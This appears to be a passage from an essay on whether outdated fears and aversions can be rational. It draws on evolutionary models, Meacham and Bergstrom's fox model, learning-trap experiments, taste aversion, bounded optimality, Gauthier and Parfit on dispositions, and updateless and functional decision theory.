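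Huneman and Martens treat a second case differently. The philosopher Samir Okasha imagines an animal choosing between a certain 5 units of energy and an equal chance of 9 or 1, which has the same average. Suppose each unit yields one offspring and the weather decides the outcome for every gambler at once. After one good year and one bad year, the gamblers' line has multiplied by 9 × 1 = 9 and the cautious line by 5 × 5 = 25, so selection favours caution. A theorist can reconcile this with expected utility by defining utility as the logarithm of the number of offspring. This fails if some risks are shared, like the weather, and others are individual, like being caught by a predator. The best choice then depends on how many other animals are gambling, which an individual probably can't track. Huneman and Martens conclude that in such cases the individual isn't B-rational.

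*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* argues, more generously, that behaviour that is irrational from an individual's perspective need not be irrational from the population's. But a population does not choose whether to gamble, and crediting the animal with its lineage's success invites the objection that philosophers call a locus shift.

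## The learning view: aversions justified by the agent's own experience

On the learning view, an animal's own experience can justify an aversion, even a mistaken one, without any appeal to its ancestors' experience. Someone who takes two apples from a barrel and finds both rotten has reason to think badly of the barrel, even if every other apple is sound. If she then avoids the barrel, she won't learn that the other apples are sound, so a mistake that began as bad luck can last for life without any fault in her reasoning.

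### The fox and the burrows

Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, model this with an imaginary fox that comes across burrows one at a time and can dig at each or walk away. A burrow holds either a rabbit, worth +1, or a badger, worth −1. Walking away is worth 0. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, so digging gains 0.5 on average. In a bad environment three quarters do, so digging loses 0.5 on average.

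The two environments are equally common, and the fox knows this, but it can find out which one it lives in only by digging. Whatever it does, it has a 5 per cent chance of dying at each step, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

A badger is three times as likely in a bad environment as in a good one. By Bayes' rule, each badger therefore triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After *b* badgers and *r* rabbits,

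$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{3^{\,b-r}}{1+3^{\,b-r}}$$

so all that matters is how far badgers are ahead. One of the foxes that Meacham and Bergstrom describe has the following history.

| Burrow | Contents | Badgers minus rabbits | Probability that the environment is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | Badger | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | Rabbit | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | Badger | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | Badger | 2 | 90% |

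At this point the fox stops digging. Since it learns nothing from burrows it leaves alone, its estimate stays at 90 per cent for the rest of its life.

A fox with only one burrow ahead of it would give up sooner, because digging after a single badger loses 0.25 on average. But a fox with many burrows ahead also has to consider what it might learn. When badgers lead by one, there is still a 25 per cent chance that the environment is good. If it is, carrying on until badgers lead by two will earn the fox about 7.0 over its remaining life. If the environment is bad, the same plan loses about 0.9. The probability-weighted average is a gain of about 1.1, so the fox should dig. When badgers lead by two, the chance of a good environment is only 10 per cent. Carrying on until they lead by three would then lose about 0.1 on average, so the fox should stop.

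Some foxes in good environments will reach that point by bad luck. Let *h* be the chance that badgers ever take a lead of one in a good environment. Either the first burrow holds a badger, or it holds a rabbit and the badgers have to make up one place and then gain another:

$$h = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 h^2$$

The applicable solution is *h* = 1/3. A lead of two requires gaining a lead of one twice, so its chance is (1/3)², or 1/9. This matches the 11.1 per cent of foxes in good environments that, after 20 burrows, wrongly think conditions are probably bad. One fox in 16 finds badgers in its first two burrows, so more than half of the mistaken foxes gave up after digging only twice. In a bad environment, only 0.2 per cent of foxes make the opposite mistake of thinking conditions are probably good, because a fox that thinks so keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

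Meacham and Bergstrom point out that any slightly more hopeful rule would earn the foxes less on average over their whole lives, even though nearly all the foxes' mistakes are pessimistic.

| The fox stops when badgers lead by | Foxes that give up in a good environment | Payoff in a good environment | Payoff in a bad environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33.3% | 6.97 | −0.91 | 3.03 |
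| Two | 11.1% | 9.08 | −1.75 | 3.67 |
| Three | 3.7% | 9.72 | −2.50 | 3.61 |
| Never stops | 0% | 10.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 |

If foxes waited for a lead of three before giving up, two thirds of those that give up by mistake would no longer do so, and the average payoff in good environments would rise by 0.64. But the average payoff in bad environments would fall by 0.75, because every fox there would have to meet an extra badger before giving up.

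The mistaken foxes are not overconfident either. Every fox in a bad environment eventually gives up if it lives long enough, and so does one in nine in a good environment. Nine of every ten foxes that give up are therefore right to do so, and each of the ten is exactly 90 per cent sure that its environment is bad. An unlucky fox could not improve its estimate by considering that some foxes give up by mistake, because it has already allowed for a 10 per cent chance that it is one of them.

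The learning view strongly justifies the fox's aversion given its evidence, but the belief behind the aversion is still false, and the aversion is bad for the fox. The fox loses an average of 0.5 at every burrow it passes, and Meacham and Bergstrom call such behaviour "truly dysfunctional".

The defence also depends on the odds the fox started with. Meacham and Bergstrom assume that it knows the correct ones. A fox that began life 90 per cent sure that conditions were bad would never dig, so it would have no experience to justify its aversion. If the fox got its starting odds from natural selection, then part of the justification comes from the ancestral past.

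### Listening at the burrow

Real animals usually get some warning of danger. In a second version of the model, the fox can listen before it digs. Badgers are in 20 per cent of burrows in both environments, but they are much louder than rabbits in a good environment and only slightly louder in a bad one. A rabbit is still worth +1, while a badger is now worth −19. The fox has to learn how loud a burrow can be before digging is no longer worth the risk.

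Rabbit noises average 0 on a scale where badger noises average 2 in a good environment and 1 in a bad one. The fox's best rule is to dig whenever the noise is below 0.11 and never when it is above 0.81. Between those levels, the best choice depends on how likely the fox thinks a bad environment is. A fox that meets a badger after a moderate noise will start avoiding moderate noises, so it can't easily discover that most of them come from rabbits.

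Listening alone teaches the fox a little, so it does not get permanently stuck. After 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of foxes in good environments are too wary and 4.5 per cent of those in bad environments are not wary enough. This imbalance is much smaller than in the first version. Some of the wary foxes have never met a badger but have, by bad luck, heard a series of noises more typical of a bad environment.

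The smoke detector principle explains why every member of a species should be jumpy, but not why a few are much jumpier than the rest. Meacham and Bergstrom's model explains this difference without supposing that anything is wrong with the jumpier ones. The specific percentages mean little, since they chose the payoffs for illustration. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out anxiety that causes the failure a person fears, as when a nervous student does badly in a test and becomes more nervous about the next.

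The woman who crosses the road to avoid a spaniel fits the model well at six but badly at forty. At six, she had met only a handful of dogs, one of which bit her, so her history was rather like that of a fox that found a badger early on. A fox can't watch other foxes dig, but the woman has since spent thirty-four years seeing dogs walk past other people without biting them, and she could learn from this without going near a dog. Her experience as a whole no longer supports the aversion, and her own estimate of the danger may already reflect that.

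### The hot stove effect

Before the fox model, Jerker Denrell and James March (2001) had described the same imbalance in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. An agent that repeats what went well and drops what went badly will keep testing the options it overrates and stop testing those it underrates, so it corrects overestimates much more often than underestimates.

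Learners are most likely to wrongly give up on risky and unfamiliar options. A risky option is more likely to look much worse than it is on the first few tries, and an unfamiliar one has no past successes to offset a bad start. Denrell and March conclude that people and firms may look averse to risk and change without disliking either. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the effect, but it also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

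*Hot Stove Effect*, a short research summary, cites a study of company executives by Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin. Executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks took on less debt and invested less. The finding fits the theory, though these executives might also have learned something true about debt. The summary also cites evidence that people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger avoids dealing with them and so never discovers the mistake.

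Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, prove that the effect can persist even when the learner understands it. Their learners process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about, yet they still make systematic errors, provided that they have a stake in the outcomes of the options they sample. The fox has a reason to stop digging because it bears the consequences of what it finds, whereas a researcher who only wanted to know how many burrows held badgers could dig up a fixed number of them.

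Le Mens and Denrell use this to explain why people tend to favour their own group. Suppose a woman forms mistaken bad first impressions of a colleague and a neighbour. She has to keep working with the colleague, so she will probably change her mind about him. She can avoid the neighbour, so that impression will probably last. She ends up preferring people she would have met whatever she thought of them, although she has judged each person fairly on what she has seen.

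This can happen even when avoidance is partial. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers learners who sample less of what they think is worse, rather than avoiding it entirely. An animal looking for its favourite plant will still come across some others, and a firm that prefers one university's graduates may still hire a few from elsewhere.

In Denrell's main example, an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average so far is positive, she tries it ten more times, but if it is negative, she tries it only once more. If her first two results average +1, they add up to 2, so her expected final average over 12 trials is 2/12, or 1/6. If they average −1, her expected final average over three trials is −2/3. Good first impressions therefore fade more than bad ones. Across all such learners, the final average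 is −0.14 instead of 0, and 59 per cent end up below zero.

This learner mistakenly trusts an average of three results as much as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner would trust the smaller sample less. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but that most of these learners still end up with estimates below the average. In one simulation, half of all options are worth more than 0 and half are worth less, and the learners know this. With very noisy payoffs, 57.7 per cent of them conclude that their own option is probably worth less than 0. The average is still right because the pessimists, who have less evidence, hold milder opinions than the smaller group of optimists.

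The foxes follow the same pattern. Half of them live in bad environments, and about 55 per cent come to think that they do. The fact that most foxes are pessimistic does not show that they reason badly.

### Learning traps in people

Experiments on people have mostly used games in which a player learns what something is worth only by choosing it. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook asked players to decide which cartoon beans to eat. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and half raised the player's energy while half lowered it. Players learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones, and they often mistook good beans for bad. The imbalance shrank when the game also revealed the value of the beans players had refused.

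In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) had 101 people play a beekeeper. There were 16 kinds of cartoon bee, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and markings. Four of the kinds were dangerous: those with a particular pair of features, such as spots and antennae. Harvesting honey from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous ones lost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive cost nothing. As part of the design, some players found out what kind of bees a hive held after avoiding it, and others did not.

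After 64 hives, all the players took a test without feedback. Those who had always found out what the bees were chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for those who had found out only when they harvested. The second group tended to avoid every bee with one of the two warning features. They also thought that 36 per cent of hives were dangerous, compared with 28 per cent in the first group, though this difference was only marginally significant. The true figure was 25 per cent.

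Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. A player who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung, so everything that happens to her seems to confirm her rule. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, report that only about 20 per cent of the participants in the 2018 experiments learned the correct rule, while about 45 per cent settled on one that used a single feature. The result seems solid, as FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The limits of learning*, records two successful repetitions. In one, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

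Early bad luck matters here, as it does for the fox. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, controlled the order in which people met the bees. When the order was random, 21.3 per cent of players ended up with a one-feature rule. The share rose to 42.7 per cent when players met dangerous bees before they had seen every kind of safe one, so that a single feature seemed to explain the stings. Even with this misleading order, the share was 8 per cent when players always found out whether the bees they had avoided were dangerous. Meeting all the safe kinds first, which was meant to protect players, did not help them.

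These players have a weaker defence than the fox. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a safe bee was worth 1 point and a dangerous one lost 3. A player with five rounds to go would meet about 20 more bees of the kind she was wrongly avoiding. If one try could settle whether that kind was safe, she would be risking 3 points to gain about 20, which is worth doing if the chance that it is safe is more than 13 per cent. Some players may have been more than 87 per cent sure that the bees were dangerous, but others probably stopped trying them too early. Players with one-feature rules finished with about 98 points, and those with the correct rule finished with 123.

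The trap also seems to depend on a shortcut that an ideal learner would not take. In a simulation by Rich and Gureckis, a learner that gradually concentrated on the most useful feature fell into the trap, but one that kept attending to all the features did not. Rich and Gureckis write that the ordinary hot stove effect, which needs only one option with variable results, has been "surprisingly difficult to produce" in laboratories, while Denrell describes the experimental support for it as good. Either way, the bee experiments show how a false aversion prevents its own correction, but they don't show that the people who had one were reasoning well.

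*Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) reports an experiment with patterned blocks that could either earn a reward or bring a penalty. Preschool and early school-aged children expected unfamiliar blocks to bring a penalty, just as adults did, but they tried more of the blocks and were better at working out the true rule. When Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the kind of evidence the other had collected, the adults learned as well as the children had, and the children as badly as the adults had.

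The adults drew much the same conclusions as the children from the same evidence, so their trouble was in what they chose to look at. Whether that makes them irrational depends on whether one judges only how an agent uses evidence or also how it gathers it. Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent includes both. But looking further has a drawback, and the children in the study were less efficient than the adults at collecting the rewards they had discovered.

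Other people can supply the missing evidence. In a study by Budiono and colleagues, players who were already following a one-feature rule continued the game either alone or while watching a computer-controlled partner that followed the correct rule. They could see the partner's choices but not the results. A third of those who watched this partner worked out the correct rule, while none of those who continued alone did. Watching a partner with a different one-feature rule hardly helped, even though that partner also approached bees that the player was wrongly avoiding.

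### Taste aversion

A person who gets sick after eating oysters may find them repulsive for years, even if a virus was the cause. Psychologists call this a learned taste aversion, and it can form after a single experience.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966) that animals are selective about which cues they associate with a harm. They gave thirsty rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click at each lick. Some of the rats then became ill from X-rays or lithium chloride, a poison, while others received electric shocks. When the taste was later tested separately from the light and noise, rats that had been ill avoided the taste but drank readily from the spout that flashed and clicked, and rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

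Learning theorists at the time generally assumed that an animal could connect any cue with any outcome about equally easily, as long as the outcome closely followed the cue. Garcia's group soon found that the assumption about timing was also wrong, since rats learned to avoid a taste even when the illness began an hour or more after they drank.

The rats were wrong about the water, which had done them no harm. But a rat can't detect X-rays, and in the wild an upset stomach is much more likely to come from something it ate than from a flash of light. Blaming the taste was a sensible inference from what the rat could know. Acting on that inference also did the rat little harm, because it could usually find something else to drink. The rats were much more selective about what they blamed than Kacelnik's chess player with her toothache.

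As with the fox, though, experience accounts for only part of the inference. One bout of illness can't teach a rat that tastes are more likely than lights to cause illness. The rat already assumes this, presumably because selection favoured the assumption, and applies it when it falls ill. A defender of the learning view can treat the assumption as part of the rat's prior probabilities.

Ilene Bernstein found the same kind of aversion in people, who had much better information than a rat. In *Learned Taste Aversions in Children Receiving Chemotherapy* (1978), Bernstein gave young cancer patients ice cream with an unusual maple and walnut flavour shortly before treatment with drugs that cause nausea. Two to four weeks later, the children could choose between more of the ice cream and a game. The ice cream was chosen by 21 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent of children who had eaten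 it without having nauseating drugs afterwards and 73 per cent of those who had had the drugs but no ice cream.

The youngest of these patients were two years old and may not have understood what was making them sick. But Bernstein and a colleague also found aversions in adult patients, who normally know that chemotherapy drugs cause nausea.

On the learning view, such a patient, unlike the rat, has no reason to avoid the ice cream. When the fox found a badger, it had reason to triple the odds that its environment was bad, because badgers were three times as common in bad environments. But the patient would have been sick whether or not anything was wrong with the ice cream. Given all her evidence, including what her doctor told her, her sickness should not change the odds that something was wrong with it.

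Whatever part of the brain forms taste aversions may well have no access to the doctor's explanation and respond correctly to the information it does have. But this doesn't show that the patient is being reasonable. The same argument would also excuse almost any reaction, since some part of a person nearly always lacks the relevant information.

The patient may not believe that the ice cream is harmful. People with taste aversions commonly say that the food now disgusts them, and it is reasonable to refuse food that one finds disgusting. But we still have to account for the disgust itself, as we do for the woman's terror of the spaniel.

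Knowing how the aversion forms helps the patient more than knowing that it is mistaken. Bernstein later worked with Debra Broberg on a study in which children ate a strongly flavoured sweet between a meal and their chemotherapy. These children were less likely to go off the food in the meal, apparently because they associated their nausea with the sweet instead. The treatment redirects this learning and does nothing to correct the children's beliefs.

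### Foods learned in hunger

Past experience can also distort preferences between things that are both good. In *State-Dependent Learned Valuation Drives Choice in an Invertebrate* (2006), Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer trained desert locusts to associate two smells with the same food, one when the locusts were hungry and the other when they were better fed. The locusts later preferred the smell they had learned when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose.

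Pompilio and Kacelnik had already found a similar preference in starlings, which sometimes chose an option with a longer wait for food because they had learned about it when hungry. The animal's present state is the same for both options, so the preference comes from its state when it learned about each.

A meal does more for a starving animal than for a well-fed one. Suppose the food was worth 10 units to the locust when it was hungry and 4 when it was not. If the locust remembers how much each option helped, it will correctly remember 10 for one smell and 4 for the other. An animal that stores a single value for each food has less to remember, and it will usually rank foods correctly if it tends to be about equally hungry when it meets each of them. The experiment instead paired each smell with a different level of hunger.

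Bad luck misled the fox, and an undetectable cause misled the rat. The locust remembers its past accurately but still has no good reason for its choice. The 6 extra units came from its hunger, and it can't get them back by choosing the same smell again. If it had remembered what the food was like instead of how much the food had helped, it would have had no reason to prefer either smell.

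## The policy view: judging the rule instead of the act

The locust's choice makes more sense as part of a rule. Supporters of the policy view judge an act by whether it comes from a good policy, program or disposition. On this view, the choice may be rational even though the locust gains nothing by it, if its brain can't run any better rule than storing a single value for each smell.

Following a rule can be better than choosing case by case, both because deciding takes time and effort and because other people treat an agent according to what they think it is disposed to do. Computer scientists and psychologists have mostly developed the first argument, and philosophers have mostly developed the second. The two arguments support different conclusions about old fears.

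### Bounded optimality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed that AI researchers look for optimal programs instead of optimal actions. Working out expected utilities takes time, so no real agent can maximise expected utility at every instant except in trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it would lose on the clock because the search might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

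Working out how much thought to give each decision also takes time, and is often harder than making the decision itself. Bhui and colleagues describe this as an infinite regress and conclude that every decision system must have some inflexible core. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing whole programs, each of which handles every decision in the agent's life. A designer can make this comparison in advance, so the agent doesn't have to.

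Let *l* be a program that a given machine can run. Let **E** be a set of environments, where each environment *E* has a probability *p*(*E*), and let *u*(*l*, *E*) be the utility of whatever happens when the machine runs the program in that environment. The value of the program is then

$$\text{Value}(l) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\,u(l, E)$$

and an agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run has a higher value. Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, although Russell and Subramanian weren't ready to say which.

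They prove simple results for agents that choose among ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure has a quality *q*, which is the expected reward from acting on its output, and a running time *t*. If each second of delay reduces the reward by *c*, the best program runs the procedure with the highest value of *q* − *ct*. If there is a fixed deadline instead, it runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In one example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. An agent with six seconds to decide should use the procedure with quality 0.5, and an agent with four seconds should use the one with quality 0.2.

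Russell and Subramanian compare their proposal to the move in moral philosophy from act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies. But they define bounded optimality only for agents and their programs, and they don't make the further claim that each act of an optimal program is rational.

The definition also doesn't specify which environments belong in **E**. A program that was optimal when the agent was in danger may be far from optimal once it is safe. Bounded optimality doesn't favour keeping the old program. Russell and Subramanian expect that a small learning agent may have no stable optimal program and will have to rewrite itself as its current program becomes obsolete.

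### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

among the heuristics that a given brain can carry out. Here *u* is the utility of the resulting decision, and the cost is the value of the time and attention that the heuristic takes away from other decisions.

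According to Lieder and Griffiths, people never have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, development and learning have usually solved it for them. Since these processes draw on limited information, Lieder and Griffiths give a second definition, in which a heuristic only has to be the best one given the information about the environment available from direct experience, indirect experience and evolutionary adaptation. This standard is relative to the past, so a heuristic can meet it and still work badly in conditions that information didn't cover.

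People tend to consider only a few of a decision's possible outcomes, often the best and the worst, which can make them too afraid of flying or too fond of lotteries. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this may come from a rational use of limited attention. People who can consider only a few outcomes would do well to include the disastrous ones, even if they then give them too much weight.

It is less clear whether this makes the frightened passenger rational. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a methodological device for building models of the mind, and deny that they designed it as a new standard for judging people. But Lieder (2020), in a summary of the research, redefines human rationality as using strategies for reasoning and deciding that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. The difference matters because the method is flexible. If a model's predictions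 fail, researchers may revise their assumptions about the mind's limits until they find a set under which the bias is optimal, and this may be possible for almost any bias. Those assumptions would provide a useful hypothesis about how the bias works, but only weak evidence that the person is rational.

People don't always fit the models, either. In perception experiments, they gather more evidence before deciding than the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

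### When a fixed fear beats checking

An example shows how a fear that does not respond to the facts could be the best rule. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in a dangerous environment or a safe one. Fleeing always loses 1 unit. Staying loses 5 units on average in the dangerous environment and 0.1 in the safe one, as in the smoke detector example. The agent can also check which environment it is in before deciding, but checking loses a further *k* units.

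| Rule | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never flee | 5 | 0.1 | 2.55 |
| Check, then flee only from danger | *k* + 1 | *k* + 0.1 | *k* + 0.55 |

If *k* is more than 0.45, always fleeing is better than checking. The agent could easily lose more than that if checking means walking up to a possible predator. It will then flee every time it is in the safe environment, and none of the other rules would serve it better.

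The result depends on how often a check has to be repeated. If one check settles the matter for *n* encounters, the loss per encounter is *k*/*n*. A check that loses 2 units isn't worth making for one encounter, but it is for five, because the loss is then 0.4 units per encounter. A fixed fear is therefore easier to defend if the agent rarely meets the thing it fears or has to check afresh each time, but neither is true of a woman who has passed dogs in the street for thirty-four years.

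Whether a fixed fear is the best rule also depends on how common danger is. If only one environment in ten is dangerous, never fleeing loses 0.59 units on average, which is less than the 1 unit lost by always fleeing. A fixed fear then can't be the best rule, however much checking loses.

Now suppose the agent learns, without losing anything, that it is in the safe environment. Fleeing still loses 1 unit and staying loses 0.1, so fleeing wastes 0.9. The size of *k* no longer matters, because *k* was what the agent would lose by getting information it now has. A rule of fleeing unless the agent knows the environment is safe does as well as always fleeing when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and better when it knows it is in the safe one.

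A defender of the fear could reply that the agent may have information it can't use. Perhaps the part of the brain that raises the alarm has no access to what the rest of the brain knows, and connecting them would use up *m* units per encounter in extra tissue or slower reactions. If the agent always knew when it was safe, the connection would save 0.45 units per encounter on average, so a fixed fear would still be the best rule if *m* were more than 0.45. This defence of the woman's fear is coherent, but its claim about brains needs evidence. Exposure therapy suggests that experience can correct such a fear even if argument can't, so a good rule for her might well include seeking treatment.

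If the agent has no information and no practical way to check, the act of fleeing itself has the highest expected utility, because fleeing loses 1 unit and staying loses 2.55 on average. We therefore don't need the policy view to defend its flight. The policy view makes a difference only when the agent knows something that its rule ignores.

### Gauthier's argument from useful dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier defended the further step from rational rules to rational acts. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both will do better if they help each other harvest. But she is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so she will gain nothing by helping him once he has helped her. He knows this, and he can tell whether a promise is sincere. If she always does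 what will be best for her from then on, she can't sincerely promise to return his help, so he won't help her and they will both harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer has the wrong account of rational deliberation. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it. So the farmer should return her neighbour's help, even though doing so is by then a pure loss to her.

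The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test of this view. A rich donor will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The donor is good at detecting intentions and doesn't care whether you drink it. By morning you will either have the money or not, so it seems pointless to drink. But if you expect to think so in the morning, you can't form the intention the night before. Gauthier says the rational person forms the intention, gets the money and drinks the toxin.

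This argument doesn't cover fears whose only advantage is that they take little thought. Gauthier accepts that real people may do better with rules of thumb, but treats these as aids for imperfect deliberators. The farmer would have her problem even if she deliberated perfectly, because her neighbour responds to the kind of person she is. A lion, by contrast, doesn't decide whether to attack by predicting what its prey would do in a safer place.

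Gauthier also came to limit how far a past commitment can bind. The test is whether keeping the commitment leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting an important job interview, may rationally break the promise if little depends on the meeting. Someone who offers $100 for an object the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to her.

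Carrying out a failed threat normally doesn't pass this test, and Gauthier admits that this undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still counts carrying out some threats as rational, because he applies the test to whole policies. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price cuts may rationally retaliate at a loss if the policy has benefited it overall. But carrying out an apocalyptic threat can't be rational, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

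### Parfit's reply

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) had already argued against the idea that a useful motive makes the acts it produces rational. In his main example, which develops an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The robber will probably kill them all even if the man opens it, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

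Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit argues that what the man does under its influence is irrational, even though restoring his sanity at that moment would also be irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour was useful, since it convinced the robber that threats were pointless. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) therefore changes the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does him no good, but it results from a state that is good for him, which on Gauthier's view is enough to make it rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, because the man's safety depends on his being in that state, and burning the manuscripts is just an unwelcome side effect.

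He also attacks the argument that we should accept Gauthier's theory because accepting it would be good for us, since a useful belief can be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that one must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie to act rationally, holding the belief would be good for them, but it wouldn't be true.

Another of Parfit's examples bears more directly on old fears. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave him. Neither can hide what they are like, so Parfit makes himself someone who ignores all threats, and this disposition saves his life on one occasion. Then, in a momentary lapse, his companion threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so if he gives in he will soon be free. If a disposition's past benefits could make an act rational, it would be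 rational for him to refuse and die.

The same reasoning would give odd results for fear. Suppose fleeing saved an agent 4 units in each of ten dangerous encounters, for a total of 40. The agent then moves to a place it knows to be safe, where each flight wastes 0.9 units. If acting on the fear remained rational until the waste exceeded the 40 units saved, the agent could rationally flee 44 more times but not 45, although nothing about its situation would have changed.

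Parfit suggests that Gauthier could say instead that an act is rational only if the disposition behind it is still good for the agent at the time. That would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out most fears that have outlived their use. Gauthier probably wouldn't defend such fears anyway. He allows people to change their minds when circumstances differ significantly from what they expected, and mismatch is such a difference.

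One can call an act irrational without calling the agent irrational. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed, which is irrational by her own standards. But losing this desire would make her work boring and her life worse overall, so she can say that her acts are irrational though she is not. The same could be said of an animal whose false alarms result from a fear that still protects it. The woman who avoids the spaniel can't say this so easily, since she would probably be better off without her fear.

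### Updateless and functional decision theory

Some newer theories of rational choice also evaluate policies, and they may seem to favour responses from the past. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) described what became known as updateless decision theory. One problem the theory addresses is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads.

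A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. But an agent that has already seen heads can no longer win anything, so paying looks like a loss. Dai's agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that was best before the coin landed.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version of the theory formally. Let *f* be a policy, let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability that events will go in way *E* if the agent has policy *f*, and let *U*(*E*) be the utility of that outcome. The value of the policy is

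$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\,U(E)$$

The agent finds the policy with the highest value without using any observation. When it then observes *X*, it does what this policy prescribes for *X*.

The agent is "updateless" in that it doesn't revise its probabilities before choosing, but it can still respond to evidence because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, where the agent predicts the colour of each ball before it is removed. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 for the second if the first was red, the same predictions an agent would make by updating in the ordinary way.

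The fear example works similarly. If the agent can tell whether its environment is dangerous, and loses nothing by checking, it has four policies to choose from.

| If dangerous | If safe | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | Flee | 1 |
| Stay | Stay | 2.55 |
| Flee | Stay | 0.55 |
| Stay | Flee | 3 |

The best policy is to flee when there is danger and stay when it is safe. An updateless agent will therefore stay in a place it knows to be safe, even though it chose its policy when danger and safety seemed equally likely. An agent can judge policies from an earlier standpoint without acting as if it were still in the earlier situation.

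Functional decision theory gives no more support to such fears. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) recommend treating a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asking which output would have the best results. This matters when someone else's behaviour depends on the same function, for example because they have predicted its output. In one such problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box, which contains $1,000. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* sets out the usual objection: taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, so it is the rational choice, and the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that a way of choosing that makes people a million dollars richer is not irrational. Gauthier and Parfit disagree in much the same way.

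*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such recommendations as a way of cooperating with one's past self rather than as part of decision theory. That wouldn't help the woman much, because she had a fright at six rather than making a commitment.

### Fear in a place known to be safe

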